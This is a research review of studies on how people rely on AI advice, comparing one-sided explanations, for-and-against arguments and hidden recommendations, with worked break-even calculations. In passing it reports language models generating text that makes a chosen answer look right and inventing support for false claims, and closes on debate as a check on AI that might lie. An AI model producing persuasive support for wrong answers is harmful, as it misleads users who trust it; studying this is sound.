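### Length and number as signs of quality

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people judge the arguments themselves, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to a cue such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. People rely more on cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the arguments.

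Their example is a student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice exam. The student reads every question and answer, and may understand and remember them all, but chooses by rules such as "a" is seldom correct. A user could likewise read all 18 reasons about a house, recall them afterwards and still have chosen the price by a shortcut, so neither reading time nor memory can show that the user weighed the evidence.

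The number of arguments can also sway people who are not overloaded. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people learn from experience that strong messages tend to be long, and so treat length as a sign of strength. They cite a 1984 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo compared messages containing three and nine arguments. According to a Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), the messages argued for a new graduation exam that would start either next year or in ten years. People who thought the exam was ten years away responded to the number of arguments, not their quality. For those who expected it next year, quality mattered, and adding weak arguments made the message less persuasive.

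This would be a problem for any experiment whose participants have little at stake, like the people whose exam was ten years away. The finding is not entirely consistent, though. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) compared two arguments with six and found that the larger number persuaded only people who expected to discuss the topic later. The others responded to how likable the communicator was. Perhaps likability was an easier cue to use than a difference of four arguments. If so, users of an AI adviser may count reasons mostly when they have no simpler cue, such as a visible recommendation.

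Language models produce long text easily, so length is a poor sign of quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of length with 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. Participants read an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. In the part that varied length, some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of the model's confidence.

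Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The researchers infer that people read the explanations superficially. However, most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right less often than the model. Reading more carefully might not have helped much, because they had so little knowledge to test the explanations against.

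Some evidence suggests that people prefer simpler explanations. *Incremental XAI* (2024) cites research in which people considered simple explanations more probable than those with more clauses, but lost trust in oversimplified ones. The two findings may be compatible. Each extra clause in an explanation of what happened is one more thing that must be true, while an extra argument for a conclusion looks like more support. For-and-against lists consist of arguments, so a longer list probably helps an option more often than it hurts it.

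### When there is no recommendation to follow

Miller has a strong reply to the last step of the overload argument. If the system gives evidence about every option and recommends none, a tired or confused user can't simply accept the machine's answer, because "there is no recommendation to follow".

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that when an issue had little personal relevance, the expertise of the source influenced people more than the quality of the arguments. An AI system that recommends a high price can benefit from its reputation in this way. If the same system argues for and against each of three possible prices, its reputation supports every list equally, so it can't settle the choice. An overloaded user might then go with a first hunch or pick at random. That could easily lead to a worse decision, but not because the user deferred to the machine.

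The reply does not cover the displays in some experiments that combine lists with a recommendation. The overload argument is strongest for these displays, because users have more to read and can easily avoid reading it by accepting the recommendation. A display can also come close to recommending an option without saying so. For example, a total at the foot of each list could make users fixate on the top option, much as Miller fears that probabilities would.

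Users can pick a favourite from the lists even without totals. The table applies a few possible shortcuts to the old house with average construction, using the invented weights from the earlier example.

| Shortcut | Low | Medium | High | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the reasons for | 2 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Reasons for minus reasons against | 0 | −2 | −2 | low |
| Strongest single reason for | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | medium |
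| Add all the weights | +1.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | low |

Subtracting the objections gives the same answer as adding all the weights, with much less effort, so a shortcut isn't always a mistake. Looking for the strongest reason gives a different answer. Counting the reasons in favour produces a tie here, but splitting one reason into several would break it. If the system replaced "good kitchen" with a modern oven, new cupboards and a large worktop, "high" would have four reasons in its favour and the other prices two each, although the evidence would be the same and "high" would still be by far the least likely price. Whoever decides how finely to divide the evidence can therefore influence users who count reasons.

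A user who chooses this way, without considering the house, shows automation bias even though the machine never gave a price. This is hard to detect because careful users may reach the same answer. Le and colleagues' evidence misled some participants into choosing "medium". They may have weighed the evidence carefully, or they may have glanced at the longest bars.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the number of reasons or words in each list while keeping its total weight the same. If people's choices moved towards the longer list, they would be using its length as a cue. The studies of argument number and explanation length do not settle this, because each message supported a single position, with no competing list for comparison.

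Following the longest list would also favour the machine's own answer only if the system wrote more about the option it rated most likely. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a language model has given an answer, it tends to generate text that makes the answer look right, which might produce a fuller case for that option. But a model asked to argue for every diagnosis might write most about the diseases its training data covers best. Users who followed the longest argument would then be drawn towards well-known diseases, whether or not the model rated them as likely.

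## The case that users weigh the effort of checking against its benefit

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often choose to accept wrong advice. The overload view instead assumes that they accept it because they can't process everything on the screen. Accepting an answer takes almost no effort, and people make the greater effort of checking it or working it out alone when they expect to gain enough from it. For example, people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, because a mistake could have serious consequences.

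If users weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, that would explain why explanations so often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the calories in a photo of food, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. To check the explanation, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which was about as much work as judging the photo themselves.

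### When an explanation is worth checking

The choice can be written as a rule:

Check if (accuracy after checking − accuracy of accepting) × value of being right > cost of checking

The value of being right is how much better off the user is with a right answer than with a wrong one. The effort of checking includes both time and mental work, measured in the same units as that value. Suppose being right is worth 100 and the AI is right 75% of the time. All the numbers in this table are invented.

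| What the user does | Accuracy | Value × accuracy | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unread | 75% | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Checks a short explanation | 80% | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Checks a two-sided explanation | 88% | 88 | 15 | 73 |

Users will check the short explanation, because checking it is worth 76 to them and accepting the answer unread is worth 75, but they will skip the two-sided explanation, because checking it is worth only 73. Accuracy therefore rises to 80% with the short explanation and stays at 75% with the two-sided one. If an experiment made everyone read the explanation they received, accuracy would be eight points higher with the two-sided explanation than with the short one. If users were free to skip it, accuracy would be five points lower.

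The result depends on the reader and the stakes. The two-sided explanation becomes worth reading if being right is worth more than about 115, or if the effort of reading it falls below 13. An expert who could read it with an effort of 8 would get a net value of 80, so the format could help experts without helping beginners.

People can also read part of an explanation. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) discusses "rational inattention", an economic theory that people choose how much information to take in because attention takes effort. They may sensibly check a few possible answers and ignore the rest. If reading only the reasons against the recommended option gave 82% accuracy and took 5 points of effort, the net value would be 77, more than any choice in the table.

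Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for a user who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. The user accepts when:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the user are right, λ is the cost of effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If γ and β add up to 100, a user who would be right 88% of the time at an effort cost of 15 will accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 73% of the time. People can therefore overrely on AI even if they are perfectly rational and know how accurate they and the AI are. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a related theoretical result. Advice that arrives before people gather their own information changes how much they gather, and it can make their final decisions worse even though they are making the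 best trade-off for themselves.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with a total of 731 online participants. Participants solved mazes by finding which of four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5%). Its explanation was the path to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The effects below are estimates from statistical models, not percentage points, so they show the direction and rough size of each difference but not how many people overrelied.

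The first study, with 340 people, used easy, medium and hard mazes (10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares) and highlighted the path for half the participants. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was 3.97 higher in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 2.53 to 5.48). The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in medium mazes, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm one (0.92, from −0.31 to 2.08). In hard mazes, the path clearly reduced overreliance, by 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76). This pattern fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, since a highlighted path saves little work in a maze they can solve at a glance.

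The second study made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people received the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), and the researchers compared them with the 170 who had already seen highlighted paths. Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path, by about 1.63 in both medium and hard mazes. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at all. Both formats show the same path, so the highlighted path probably reduced overreliance more because users didn't have to match words to the maze. For-and-against explanations in prose may have the same drawback as written directions if users must work out which part of the problem each reason refers to.

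The third study tested ways to make the AI's mistakes obvious in hard mazes. For 16 people the path stopped when it hit a wall, and for 15 it turned blue after the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion, but each person saw only about three, so this result comes from about 45 judgements. Besides saving effort, the colour practically marked the error for people, and an AI that could mark its own mistakes so reliably could correct them instead.

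In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). The highlighted path reduced it by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36), so a clear explanation seems to have reduced overreliance more than a fiftyfold increase in the bonus did.

The fifth study measured what explanations were worth to 76 people. They chose between a suggestion alone for 100 credits and a suggestion with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer changed after each choice until it neared the amount at which the person had no preference between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more credits (worth about two cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions.

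The studies of difficulty do not prove that people chose whether to check, since someone who tried to follow the written directions and failed might also have accepted the AI's suggestion. The bonus study is better evidence, because extra pay makes people more willing to check without making the maze easier.

It is less clear how far the findings apply to arguments in text. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried a task in which people answered questions using one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted. The effects did not look large, so they stopped early and did not report the values. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim, which is plausible because at least 17 of 57 participants in one group described skimming, scanning or searching. Still, a for-and-against explanation is also text, so it is more like those paragraphs than like a line drawn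 through a maze.

Explanations as convenient as that line are also rare. Vasconcelos says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than the task takes to do by hand.

### Explanations that let users verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Its standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It lists 29 results from earlier research, 24 of them with explanations that did not allow verification. In 21 of those 24, the team failed to reach complementary performance, and in the other three it did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence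 scores. In all five cases with verifiable explanations, including the mazes, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. One sentence from a trusted source can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. But a reader can't tell from highlighted phrases alone whether a film review is positive, because a critic may praise the special effects and still dislike the film.

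Fok and Weld also imagine a maze task that is closer to a for-and-against explanation, in which the user must decide which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. They expect that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the user could not compare it with the others, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test this. The user would also have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit, which is hard to check.

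The same reasoning supports giving evidence about all three prices in the house example, but the user also has to be able to check that evidence. Anyone can see that a house is old, but few people could confirm that its age has a weight of −0.7 for "high". Fok and Weld say that lists of important features rarely allow verification, and that verification is less useful when the outcome depends partly on chance. They expect evaluative AI to raise cognitive load, but think that easily verified reasons could reduce the added load.

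Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of overreliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer when unsure is clearly sensible, but it counts as overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would judge people by whether they rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. By that standard, the user in the worked example who skips the two-sided explanation still makes a mistake, because reading it would raise accuracy from 75% to 88%. Skipping it is sensible only if the user's effort counts too.

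### Law-admission questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and paid them for each right answer. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its ten answers were right. The students were in four groups of 20, and each group saw something different alongside the answer.

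| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each choice | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one. Students who did not recover may have chosen a different wrong answer, so overreliance with the language-model explanation was at most 52.5%.

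With the language-model explanation, students agreed more often with the AI's right answers and also recovered more often from its wrong ones, as one would expect if the text helped them check the answer. If it had only made the AI more persuasive, they would have recovered less often. Their accuracy also exceeded the model's own 60%. The groups were small, though, with 80 wrong answers in each. Students recovered in 38 of those cases with the explanation and in 22 without one.

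The prompt specified one or two sentences about each of the four choices, and students saw the output unedited. The text therefore covered every option, like the maze with all three paths drawn. It was not a full for-and-against explanation, because the prompt did not require reasons on both sides of each choice.

The result is hard to explain on either of the earlier accounts. The expert explanations came from an older study by Bansal and colleagues, and Fok and Weld had classified them as not verifiable. Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that explanations on the LSAT were too complicated to help. Both groups of researchers could reply that the language model's text was easier to check. Students did rate it as clearer than the expert text (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5), but Cohen and colleagues did not measure how much effort checking took or whether students could verify the arguments.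 Without these measurements, researchers can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that checking took a lot of effort or very little.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit in visual puzzles, where 100 students had to choose the missing panel in a pattern. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with it, and no kind of additional information was reliably better than the AI's answer alone. Written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also an old model, had the lowest recovery rate, 16.2%, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Matching a written explanation to a visual pattern may take extra work, as matching written directions to a maze does. But the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so we can't tell whether this extra work explains the different results.

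### What happens when rewards rise

People should make less use of a demanding explanation whether they are weighing effort against benefit or are overloaded. Raising the reward for being right while keeping the explanation the same should help distinguish the two. In the worked example, raising the value of being right from 100 to 120 makes the two-sided explanation worth reading, because the gain of 15.6 exceeds the effort, which is valued at 15. Accuracy should then rise from 75% to 88%. If the explanation exceeds the user's working memory, a higher reward may make the user spend longer on it, but accuracy should improve much less.

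The clearest test would vary both the reward and the length of a for-and-against explanation. Existing studies of rewards have not done this, but they show that incentives change how people use AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was almost always wrong on these questions.

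In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people who had access to the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without, and answered correctly 16% of the time, compared with 11%. People without the AI were right 27% or 28% of the time, with or without money at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to use it. Overload probably doesn't explain the remaining gap between people with and without the AI, because the AI's answers were brief.

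But the gap is also hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. In another experiment with the same payments, people with access to the AI answered 17% of questions correctly and about 81% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2%. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, when they could have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so they badly overestimated their chances of being right. Shaw and Nave (2026) likewise found that incentives and feedback on each question improved performance but did not stop people from deferring to a faulty AI.

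Holstein and colleagues rewarded independent effort directly. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and could either accept the AI's label or solve each image themselves. Without a bonus for independent work, they accepted the label for 50.5% of images. With a bonus offered only for images on which the AI was not confident, acceptance fell to 19.9%. This bonus also increased reported cognitive load, so here a higher load went with less reliance on the AI, which counts against a simple version of the overload view.

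Accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. People relied less on the AI even for images where it did better than they did. A bonus on every image slightly reduced accuracy, and many people collected it by choosing to solve the image themselves and then giving the AI's answer.

### What users cannot know before reading

To weigh effort against benefit, users must know how much checking would improve their accuracy, but they can't know this before they read the explanation. They can see at a glance that it is long, so the effort is much easier to judge than the benefit. Users who overestimate the AI's accuracy will also underestimate the benefit of checking. Someone who believes the AI is right 90% of the time expects an explanation to improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points, so they won't read one that would take enough effort to require a 15-point gain.

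Unlike many users of AI advice, the maze participants practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether their answer was right, so they could discover how often the AI made mistakes and how easy those mistakes were to spot from the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues added this training because people in pilot studies behaved erratically until they were familiar with the task and the AI.

They may not learn from experience either. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users choose between solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it. They learn how well the AI really did only when they verify, and otherwise get a vaguer, overly favourable impression. A real user in this position who stopped checking would be unlikely to discover that checking had become worthwhile.

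Average accuracy is also a poor guide to any single case. In the worked example, the two-sided explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 88%. If it never leads users to reject a right answer, it corrects about half of the AI's mistakes. At that rate, it would raise accuracy by about 26 percentage points in cases where the AI has only an even chance of being right, which is more than enough to justify effort equivalent to 15 points. A user who could recognise such cases would read the explanation only for them.

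## Whether arguments on both sides stop people accepting wrong advice

Most people who ask an AI system a question get an answer followed by a paragraph supporting it, so a for-and-against explanation has to improve on that format. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how the supporting paragraph affects reliance. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with answers attributed to a fictional language model called "Theta". The researchers had prepared the answers with GPT-4o and made half of them wrong.

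| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The explanation reduced underreliance by 11 percentage points and increased overreliance by about 5. Links without an explanation reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points, although people clicked them only about a quarter of the time.

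People who saw a bare answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer was usually the one people would have guessed without advice. Part of the 78.2% therefore reflects people's own mistakes, and the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

A one-sided explanation can also reveal a mistake. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

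In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, whereas Kim and colleagues' explanations helped more with right answers than they hurt with wrong ones. The 320 participants were given predictions from GPT-4o and judged whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Compared with a bare prediction, neutral explanations raised reliance more than extremely persuasive ones did, perhaps because people found the persuasive ones overdone.

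### Counter-arguments next to a recommendation

The smallest change a designer can make is to keep the AI's recommendation and add an argument for another answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The AI, an early language model called RoBERTa, was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, close to people's accuracy without it.

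Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some people also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, and others saw explanations of the AI's top two answers. For a review, the top-two version highlighted words that suggested a positive verdict in one colour and words that suggested a negative one in another. Because there were only two possible verdicts, this amounted to a for-and-against explanation. The LSAT version was less complete because it gave a supporting argument for two of the four choices and no objections to either.

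None of these explanations improved accuracy over the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when a one-sided explanation was added. In all three tasks, the difference between explaining one answer and explaining two could have been due to chance. But in a pilot study, one-sided explanations made people follow wrong recommendations more often. The effect was weaker when the highlights covered both verdicts.

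Bansal and colleagues also built an adaptive version, which explained both answers only when the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but again were no more accurate. The mix of cases helps to explain why. In each set of 50 reviews, the system explained both answers for 25. The AI was wrong about 7 of these and right about the other 18, so the rule had picked out all but one of its eight errors. But a reader who became equally sceptical about all 25 would reject good advice more than twice as often as bad. To become more accurate, readers had to tell the wrong advice from the right, and the coloured highlights gave them little help with that.

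In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 participants four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first answer alone, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and gave a final probability. Half of them read an argument for each answer before the discussion. All participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right about exactly three of each person's four questions.

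Recchia and colleagues are inconsistent about which of two old models wrote those arguments. They name GPT-4 when they introduce the study and ChatGPT 3.5 in their appendix. The appendix is probably right, since it describes the stored texts in detail and the conversations also used GPT-3.5.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious. After the conversation, their odds on the model's answer had roughly tripled, while those of people who had not read the arguments had increased fivefold. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but that comparison was exploratory. A planned test of whether the arguments made people follow the model more selectively found no effect.

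Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the model alone scored 75%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but this is only weak evidence that the arguments have no effect. If they had raised accuracy by 16 points on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, and nowhere else, overall accuracy would have risen by about four points, which is probably too little to detect with 384 answers per group.

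The arguments worsened Brier scores, from 0.329 to 0.376. Recchia and colleagues explain that both groups were similarly accurate, but people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in a model that was right three times in four. An adviser with a worse record would have punished that confidence. (Scores this high at about 70% accuracy suggest that the researchers added up the squared gaps for both answers, which doubles the score as defined earlier.)

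A further difficulty is that the model did not always keep to its wrong answer during the conversation. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

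### Arguments without a recommendation

The two experiments with the largest effects also removed the AI's recommendation. Si and colleagues asked people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations from Wikipedia passages, and its one-sided explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time. This table divides the claims by whether that verdict was right, even for participants who never saw it.

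| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where the one-sided verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Supporting and refuting arguments | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

When the one-sided verdict was wrong, showing people arguments on both sides instead raised their accuracy from 35% to 56%. But people with no help reached 49%, so most of the improvement came from removing bad advice rather than from a better grasp of the facts. When the verdict was right, showing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. People shown the raw passages did about as well as those shown both arguments, with no statistically significant difference in either case.

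People usually decided by comparing how convincing the two sides were, which worked badly when GPT-3.5 invented support for the wrong side. For example, one false claim said that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The refuting text correctly ranked him fifth, while the supporting text repeated that he ranked third. Both texts cited Wikipedia, and some readers believed the supporting one.

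About a quarter of the reasons people gave were that both texts had ended up supporting the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue its assigned side, which a reader could take as a sign that the side was indefensible. Stronger models should fail in this way less often, so readers would lose a useful clue. Readers of one-sided explanations would lose a clue too, since people who resisted those explanations mostly did so after noticing that the text contradicted itself.

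Each format had only 16 people, so the results for wrong verdicts come from about 70 judgements per group. Le and colleagues had a much larger sample of 302 people, who priced twelve houses with the help of a simple classifier that was wrong about half of them. One group saw the classifier's answer and the evidence for and against it. A second saw the evidence on all three possible prices but no answer. A third saw the same evidence as the first group but wasn't told which price it concerned.

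| Shown with the house | Matched wrong answers | Departed from right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |
| Evidence on one unnamed price | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the best evidence that for-and-against explanations protect people from wrong advice. Overreliance fell by about 21 points, and underreliance rose by about 7. Brier scores also improved, unlike in Recchia and colleagues' study, but the classifier here was wrong twice as often, so confidence in its advice was less likely to improve a person's score.

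As the third row shows, people who saw evidence on a single unnamed price matched wrong answers just as rarely as people who saw evidence on every price. Hiding the recommendation was therefore enough to produce the whole fall in overreliance. The evidence on the other prices helped people find the right answer, reducing underreliance from 41.3% to 24.4%. In this experiment, adding that evidence made up for the good advice lost by hiding the recommendation, although advocates usually recommend the format as a guard against bad advice.

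Si and colleagues had no group of this kind. Only their one-sided text contained a verdict, so its absence from the two-sided text could explain much of their result too. Bansal and colleagues left the recommendation on screen and saw little change in accuracy, which fits this explanation. Kornowicz varied the recommendation and the evidence separately, in an experiment that is mainly relevant to cognitive load.

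Le and colleagues also asked a separate group of 95 people to explain their choices in writing. For one house, the evidence for "low" was about as strong as the evidence for "medium". People who saw both sets of evidence noticed that the choice was close, which a recommendation would have hidden. They then turned to the features they considered most important. One person, for example, chose "medium" because the age of the house counted heavily against "low".

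It failed when the evidence agreed on a wrong answer. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". Their example is the expensive house, mentioned earlier, that everyone with the full evidence priced as "medium" because every feature supported that price. A user can't tell such a display from one in which all the evidence points to the right price, because both come from the same model's weights of evidence. If the model has learnt something false about houses, its reasons for the wrong answer and against the right one will both be mistaken.

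The researchers deliberately included three houses on which the classifier was wrong and unsure, and three on which it was wrong and confident. The average fall in overreliance may therefore understate the benefit when the classifier was unsure and overstate it when the classifier was confident.

### The AI accuracy at which the formats tie

In both of these experiments, people who saw both sides accepted less wrong advice and less right advice, so the better format depends on how often the AI is right, as it did in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Suppose it is right in a share *a* of cases, and that the for-and-against format lowers overreliance by G points and raises underreliance by L points. If both errors are equally bad, the formats tie when:

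G × (1 − a) = L × a, which gives a = G ÷ (G + L)

In Si and colleagues' study, G is 21 and L is 14, so the two formats tie when the AI is right 60% of the time. In Le and colleagues' study, G is 20.6 and L is 6.6, so they tie when it is right about 76% of the time. The for-and-against format is better below the break-even point, and the recommendation is better above it. Neither team published these break-even points, which are calculated from the reported averages.

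| AI accuracy | Fact-checking: right answers, one-sided | Fact-checking: right answers, two-sided | House prices: reliance errors, recommendation | House prices: reliance errors, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 65% | 46% | 39% |
| 60% | 66% | 66% | 40% | 36% |
| 78% | 76% | 69% | 30% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 71% | 23% | 27% |
| 95% | 84% | 72% | 21% | 26% |

GPT-3.5 was 78% accurate in the fact-checking experiment, which is above the break-even point. At that accuracy, the one-sided explanation scores about six points higher than the two-sided one, even though it misled people badly whenever it was wrong. The house experiment appears to favor the two-sided format mainly because Le and colleagues chose houses on which the classifier was wrong half the time.

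Both break-even points are rough. If we shift G and L by one standard error each, in opposite directions, the fact-checking figure ranges from 40% to 76% and the house-price figure from 65% to 86%. The house-price figure also depends on how the researchers counted overreliance. Their printed formula includes any wrong price given when the AI is wrong. If they used it, 76% is also the break-even point for accuracy. If they counted only answers that matched the AI's, some people who avoided its wrong price must have picked another wrong one. If half of them did, the gain in accuracy on wrong advice would be about 10 points, and the break-even point would drop to 61%.

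Taken at face value, the calculation counts against showing people both sides, because as models improve, wrong advice becomes rarer and rejecting good advice lowers accuracy more. With a model that is right 95% of the time, reading both sides would lower people's accuracy in the fact-checking task by about 12 points.

But this assumes that the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice don't depend on the model, which is doubtful. A strong model's remaining errors may be ones it can generate good arguments for, and then people who read both sides would catch fewer of them. On the other hand, a strong model's arguments for the truth may be so much better than its arguments against it that readers seldom reject right answers, and L would shrink. People may also stop reading explanations in either format after watching a model succeed for weeks.

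The two-sided format could also still help in areas where an otherwise strong model is often wrong. If a model were right only half the time on rare diseases, the format would do better there by either estimate. Bansal and colleagues used this reasoning for their adaptive version, but they set the threshold too high. The AI was still right on about 72% of the reviews below it, which is above the break-even point for fact-checking and only just below the one for house prices.

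### When one error costs more than the other

The tie also moves if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. Let k be the ratio of the two harms. The for-and-against format is then better when:

k > (L × a) ÷ (G × (1 − a))

If an AI is right 90% of the time, the fact-checking figures imply that showing arguments on both sides reduces overall harm only when accepting a wrong answer is at least 6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The ratio is about 3 for the house-price figures. At 95% accuracy, the ratios rise to about 13 and 6. Harms can easily differ by this much. An engineer who wrongly accepts advice that a bridge is safe may cause deaths, while one who wrongly rejects it pays for another inspection.

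Underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, can be more dangerous than overreliance. Suppose an AI correctly identifies a skin lesion as melanoma, but the doctor reads the reasons against the diagnosis and rejects it. The patient may die. If the AI wrongly identifies melanoma and the doctor accepts the diagnosis, the patient has an unnecessary biopsy. The harms are reversed when the AI says the lesion is harmless, so in this example counter-arguments would help the doctor mainly in that case. A system that attached them equally to every answer could save patients whose melanoma the AI missed, but lead to the deaths of others whose melanoma it correctly identified. None of the four experiments weighted errors by their consequences, so their results count a harmful error the same as a minor one.

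### Arguments that answer each other

The texts about Joe Torre's record did not refer to each other. A reader saw "third" in one and "fifth" in the other, and neither writer had to defend the number. In a debate, each side can read the other's argument and attack it. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

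Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Judges who had not read the story had to choose between two answers. Two debaters who had read it each argued for a different answer and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

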